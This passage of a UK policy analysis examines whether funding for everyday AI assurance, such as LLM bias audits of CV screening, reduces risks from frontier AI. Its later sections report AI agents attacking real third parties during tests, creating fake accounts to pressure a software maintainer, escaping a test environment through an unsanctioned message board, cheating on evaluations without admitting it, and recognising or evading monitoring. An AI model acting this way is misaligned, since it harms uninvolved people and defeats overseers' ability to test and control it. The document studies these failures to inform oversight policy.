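The government justified the break-up by saying that "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy", so the departments responsible for business, culture and public services should each handle their own part. That is a reasonable argument for moving Innovate UK closer to business policy. There was also a good argument for moving AISI closer to the prime minister, because its predecessor, the 2023 taskforce, had reported partly to Sunak and moved unusually fast.

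The move leaves no single minister below the prime minister clearly responsible for both everyday and advanced AI. This matters most for assurance, on which DSIT officials had planned to work with AISI. Departments can still cooperate if someone arranges it.

### The letters of November 2026

By the autumn, AISI's closeness to the prime minister had begun to matter. On 29 November its directors sent him a four-page letter about the growing risks from advanced AI, which AISI published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript of the exchange.

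In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought it highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they wrote that they believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it if things continued as they were. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

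These passages contain a warning but no demands, and they do not mention business adoption or the assurance market. They are still relevant to both, because many firms build their products on the models that worried AISI.

The requests came from Burnham. His office published his own two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), that evening, a few hours after setting out his position in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wanted other countries to agree on four principles, and planned to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on them:

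- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The independent checks Burnham described would amount to assurance, though he did not use that word. He told the committee that the experts might work inside the AI companies. If he succeeds, frontier developers would face the kind of outside scrutiny that DSIT had been trying to encourage as a business service. He did not say whether the experts would come from AISI, private firms or somewhere else. This may become clear when AISI publishes details of new international standards, which it is to do before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

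Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who had helped produce a parliamentary report on AI safety two weeks earlier, asked whether the companies would cooperate. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene. This is encouraging, but it does not address Byrne's example, because a company can want rules in general and still withhold information about its own models.

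Burnham urged developers to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but did not yet require either. The only legislation in his announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. The bill would require a water company to report a serious cyber-attack within 24 hours, whereas the announcement contained no similar legal duty for an AI developer that discovers a dangerous failure in its own model.

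The plans did include adoption. Burnham told the committee that AI could greatly improve health research and productivity, and he announced a new Cabinet committee, which he would chair, to pursue AI's opportunities while managing it safely. Ministers could use the new committee to settle questions that cross the new departmental boundaries, including who is responsible for assurance.

### How the sums compare

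The same announcement mentioned another £500 million from the Budget, but AISI will receive only part of it. The money is for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear whether the £500 million includes the Treasury's additional £120 million for AISI. The Prime Minister's Office said the £500 million came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £200 million is less than the £240 million DSIT reported for AISI alone, so the two figures probably cover different things.

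The table therefore uses the £240 million, the clearest recent figure for AISI alone. The sums cover different periods and pay for different things, so they are a poor guide to how much the government values each kind of work. AISI pays permanent staff and runs tests, while most of the other money is for grants. The 2025 Spending Review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29, so if the £240 million covers three years, AISI would get roughly £80 million a year. Ministers have not given an end date for the new BridgeAI money, though DSIT said in January that the expansion would help thousands of businesses before the end of this Parliament, which can last until 2029.

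| Funding | Announced sum | Period | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAI, 2023 | £100 million | From April 2023 | Spreading AI in four sectors that used little of it |
| BridgeAI, 2026 | £100 million | No end date announced | Testing British AI products in working businesses |
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Just over £500,000 in awards | October 2023 to March 2025 | Developing ways to audit AI for bias |
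| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | Announced September 2025; no end date announced | New ways of finding and addressing risks from highly capable AI |
| AISI | £240 million, before later additions | 2025 Spending Review, probably to 2028–29 | Testing frontier models and researching AI safety |

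## Does assurance for everyday AI reduce risks from advanced AI?

The Fairness Innovation Challenge, which Innovate UK delivered for DSIT, received the smallest sum in the table. It is a good test case because the teams finished their work and DSIT published their findings in *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). According to The Open University, which was one of the winners, four of the 75 bids succeeded. DSIT's final figure for the grants is over £465,000, slightly below the earlier figure.

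### Four searches for bias

Three of the projects each examined a single system:

- The Open University studied its own software, which makes predictions about students' progress and alerts their tutors. The team found gender and disability bias that varied from module to module.
- King's College London studied a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrests. On more than 10,000 patient records, it did worse for people with short medical records, such as younger patients and emergency admissions. Its training data also contained too few women.
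- The Alan Turing Institute studied FinBERT, a model that judges whether financial news is positive or negative. The team found no significant gap between the Global North and the Global South, but adding a strongly positive statement or a large number could change the model's verdict.

DSIT concluded that every project had found some bias. The FinBERT result supports this only weakly, because the team's clearest finding was that someone could mislead the model, which is as much a security flaw as a fairness flaw.

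The fourth project dealt with CV screening. Coefficient Systems and Bays Consulting won £100,000 for it, according to ACE (2024), a Home Office innovation unit that both companies had supplied. The companies reviewed the screening products on sale and found that many were "black boxes" whose workings outsiders could not examine. Their experiment used nine large language models rather than the finished products.

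For each of four jobs, the team had a language model write eight almost identical CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. Each name suggested a sex and one of four ethnic groups, presumably with one CV for each combination. Each of the nine models then ranked the eight CVs 200 times per job. An unbiased model would put each CV first about 25 times in 200. Instead, the models favoured some groups, and which groups they favoured varied by job. One model favoured black applicants for a human resources role and Asian applicants for a software engineering role. It also tended to favour women for the first and men for the second.

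The team compared the models using disparate impact ratios. This ratio usually divides one group's success rate by another's, so if a model picks 10% of women and 20% of men, the ratio is 0.5. The team also built Fairground, an open-source toolkit that lets developers test their own screening software for bias.

### A frontier evaluation for comparison

In September 2026 AISI published a very different kind of evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Over the summer, several models had attacked real third parties while taking cyber security tests. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the new model would do the same. In a supply-chain attack, someone slips malicious code into software that other people install.

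The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra five times through each of 100 scenarios. The model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets, and previous attempts had failed. Someone seemed to have left the internet connected, but other language models made up the result of every command, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real system. The researchers recorded how far it went, from looking into an outsider's software to creating a fake identity and, at worst, trying to deliver malicious code.

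GPT-6 Astra reached the worst stage in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In the ten scenarios that provoked Astra most, it acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. This fell to 4 of 49 when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. Clearer instructions are therefore worthwhile for any business that uses an AI agent, though they did not eliminate the problem.

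| | CV-screening project | AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers examined | Whether nine models rank equally qualified applicants differently by ethnicity or sex | Whether one model attacks people and systems outside its task |
| Who granted access | Probably nobody, beyond the models' ordinary terms of use; sellers of finished products could refuse | OpenAI, voluntarily, including the model's full written reasoning and a version without its cyber safeguards |
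| When the test happened | Probably after the models' release | Before public release |
| What counted as failure | Rankings that favour a group when qualifications are the same; no published pass mark | Any action that affects targets outside the permitted list |

Neither set of testers could keep a product off the market, though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on AISI's alignment tests.

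### The case that assurance helps

The CV team set out to study recruitment software and ended up testing general-purpose models, which many everyday products now run on. A fault that an auditor finds in one of these products may come from the underlying model, in which case other products built on that model could share it. AISI has an interest in this too. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists six priority areas, including the risks that emerge as frontier AI spreads through the economy and society.

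The same measures could also help auditors of both everyday and advanced AI. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends international standards, better information sharing between assurers, and rules that give outside assurers access to systems and documents. The organisation, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, also wants governments to support AI safety institutes. For example, an auditor might notice that a bank's customer-service agent began ignoring its limits after a model update. If the auditor could report this to AISI, the institute could check whether the update had affected the model elsewhere.

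Some of the sharing already goes from frontier safety to everyday AI. In June 2026, AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations for anyone to use, so auditors of everyday AI can use tools the government funded for frontier safety.

Assurance for everyday AI could also make independent checking normal. If companies get used to outsiders inspecting their recruitment software, frontier developers may find it harder to refuse similar inspections. This is plausible, but the leading developers promised the government access to their models before Innovate UK had awarded any of the fairness grants, which counts against the argument.

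Nobody seems to have made any of these arguments about Innovate UK's funding in particular. Partnership on AI writes about assurance in general. The closest British example is DSIT's fund for assuring highly capable AI, though Innovate UK may not be responsible for it. Coefficient and Bays planned a service for "AI safety accreditation and assurance", but their published findings are about discrimination in hiring.

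### The case that it does not

The main objection is that the worst risks may appear before there is any product to audit. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception and similar behaviour, makes this point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A developer often uses a new model internally long before releasing it. During that time a misaligned model, one that does not reliably act as its developer intends, might set up an unauthorised copy of itself or tamper with its successor. An audit of a customer's product would come too late to prevent this and would not cover the developer's internal use of the model.

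*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes AISI's tests for a related danger. AISI placed four Anthropic models in 297 scenarios in which they worked as research agents inside an AI company, and none started to sabotage safety research. When AISI gave the models a task history that already contained sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time. These results are fairly reassuring, although AISI warned that the models could distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked. An audit of recruitment software could not have produced this kind of evidence.

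The other objection is that wider use of AI gives models more opportunities to do damage, and ministers support assurance partly because they want more businesses to use AI. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) supports one step of this argument, that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. AISI uses the point to argue for better monitoring, not slower adoption, and again nobody appears to have applied it to Innovate UK's funding.

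The argument would be weak against most of BridgeAI's early work, because tools such as the bakery's sales forecasts have little access to anything dangerous. It is stronger against the 2026 expansion, because that will pay for trials in live operations, and some of the products may be agents that can send messages, run code or change records.

### When the tests themselves went wrong

An audit is useful only if a system behaves in deployment much as it did in testing. Two incidents in July 2026 cast doubt on whether systems behave this consistently.

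In the first, OpenAI agents being tested got past their limits and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) concluded that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing. The damage here happened during testing, which auditors usually treat as a safe stage before use. Apollo Research added that outside testers who saw only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

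The second incident happened at AISI, which had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

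AISI (2026) reported that its failure to contain a model caused no real-world harm. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluations around the end of September, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If a specialist government institute could not prevent this, a small assurance firm should not attempt similar tests without much better security than it is likely to have.

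AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), is more informative about audits in general. The researchers recreated the attack in a simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

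Most of the other models tested had a similar gap between their answers and their actions, so an auditor cannot rely on asking a model what it would do. Asking a model what it has done is not much more reliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating had tried it at least some of the time, and that the models did not reliably admit it.

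In simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, newer Anthropic models attacked much less often or not at all. These models also more often identified the scenario as a possible alignment test, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had become safer or merely better at detecting tests.

AISI returned to the problem on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This does not show that the model behaved differently as a result, but the same report describes OpenAI's finding that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests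 could look harmless until its release.

This affects everyday audits too. Recruiters rarely receive eight CVs that are identical except for the names, so a capable model could easily recognise such a set as a bias test. The models in the CV project showed bias anyway, so they were evidently not hiding it, but if a newer model showed no bias, that result would be less convincing.

Auditors of everyday AI can look at thousands of real applications and compare how often the software rejects each group. The Open University team recommended something similar, that universities monitor fairness continuously instead of checking once. Organisations struggle to collect the demographic data they need for this, but it is possible because unfair rankings are frequent and each one does limited damage. The approach would not work for models that escape human control, because nobody can wait for enough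 cases to produce similar statistics.

### Proposals for stronger checks, and the government's answer

People who make these objections mostly want more independent checking, done earlier and inside the developers. Apollo Research proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same access as a company's employees. This would also help with timing. Some testers told Axios they were getting far less time to study models before release. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument.

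*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a law that would turn AISI into an independent regulator issuing three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations, and operators of very large computing facilities would need another. The third would cover applications built on a licensed model. A BridgeAI grantee might need an application licence, but approval would be automatic unless its product made the model significantly more capable, so most of the burden would fall on the largest companies.

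ControlAI also wants to ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. A ban is much more contentious than auditing, and Parliament could give AISI a legal right to inspect models without banning such AI.

The government had responded to both kinds of proposal before the summer's incidents and accepted neither. In October 2025 a peer asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. Lloyd replied that it was committed to scientific research, and that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan gave the same answer about regulation and added that AISI's findings lead companies to change their models before deployment.

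If so, voluntary testing reduces risk. But point-of-use regulation does not cover models that are not yet in use, so the government has only AISI's voluntary tests for those.

In September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident, and what rules required companies to report such incidents. In November Burnham called for independent checks but left them voluntary.

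### Which parts carry over

Experimental method carries over best from everyday AI assurance to advanced AI. The CV team changed applicants' names to see whether the rankings changed, and AISI's researchers changed the facts in Mythos 5's notes to see whether it stopped attacking. Both teams repeated their tests many times because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Someone who learned to audit recruitment software would have some of the skills AISI needs, but not the expertise in cyber security or in containing a dangerous model.

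Controls on everyday AI products also apply to advanced AI, and they reduce risk more directly. A business can limit what an agent can access, log its actions and require a person to approve the important ones. These precautions help whether the agent is unreliable or seriously misaligned. Souly and colleagues likewise concluded that defences such as monitoring and sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment) are increasingly critical. If Innovate UK required an independent check of such controls before a live trial, its funding would reduce the harm an advanced model could do through that firm's systems. Bias tests and courses on management standards would not reduce that risk.

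Access rules and incident reports could in principle carry over to advanced AI. But an employer that lets an auditor inspect its recruitment software does not give anyone the right to inspect the underlying model, and an incident report is useful to AISI only if AISI receives it.

Testing whether a model ranks job applicants fairly does not show whether it would attack uninvolved people's systems during a hacking exercise, or vice versa.

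The commercial incentive does not carry over either. Firms buy assurance because their customers, insurers or regulators want it. When a developer uses an unreleased model internally, no customer can ask for a check, and the people the model would harm if it escaped may never have heard of it. More money for everyday assurance would not change this. Outside checks before release depend on the developer's consent or a legal requirement.
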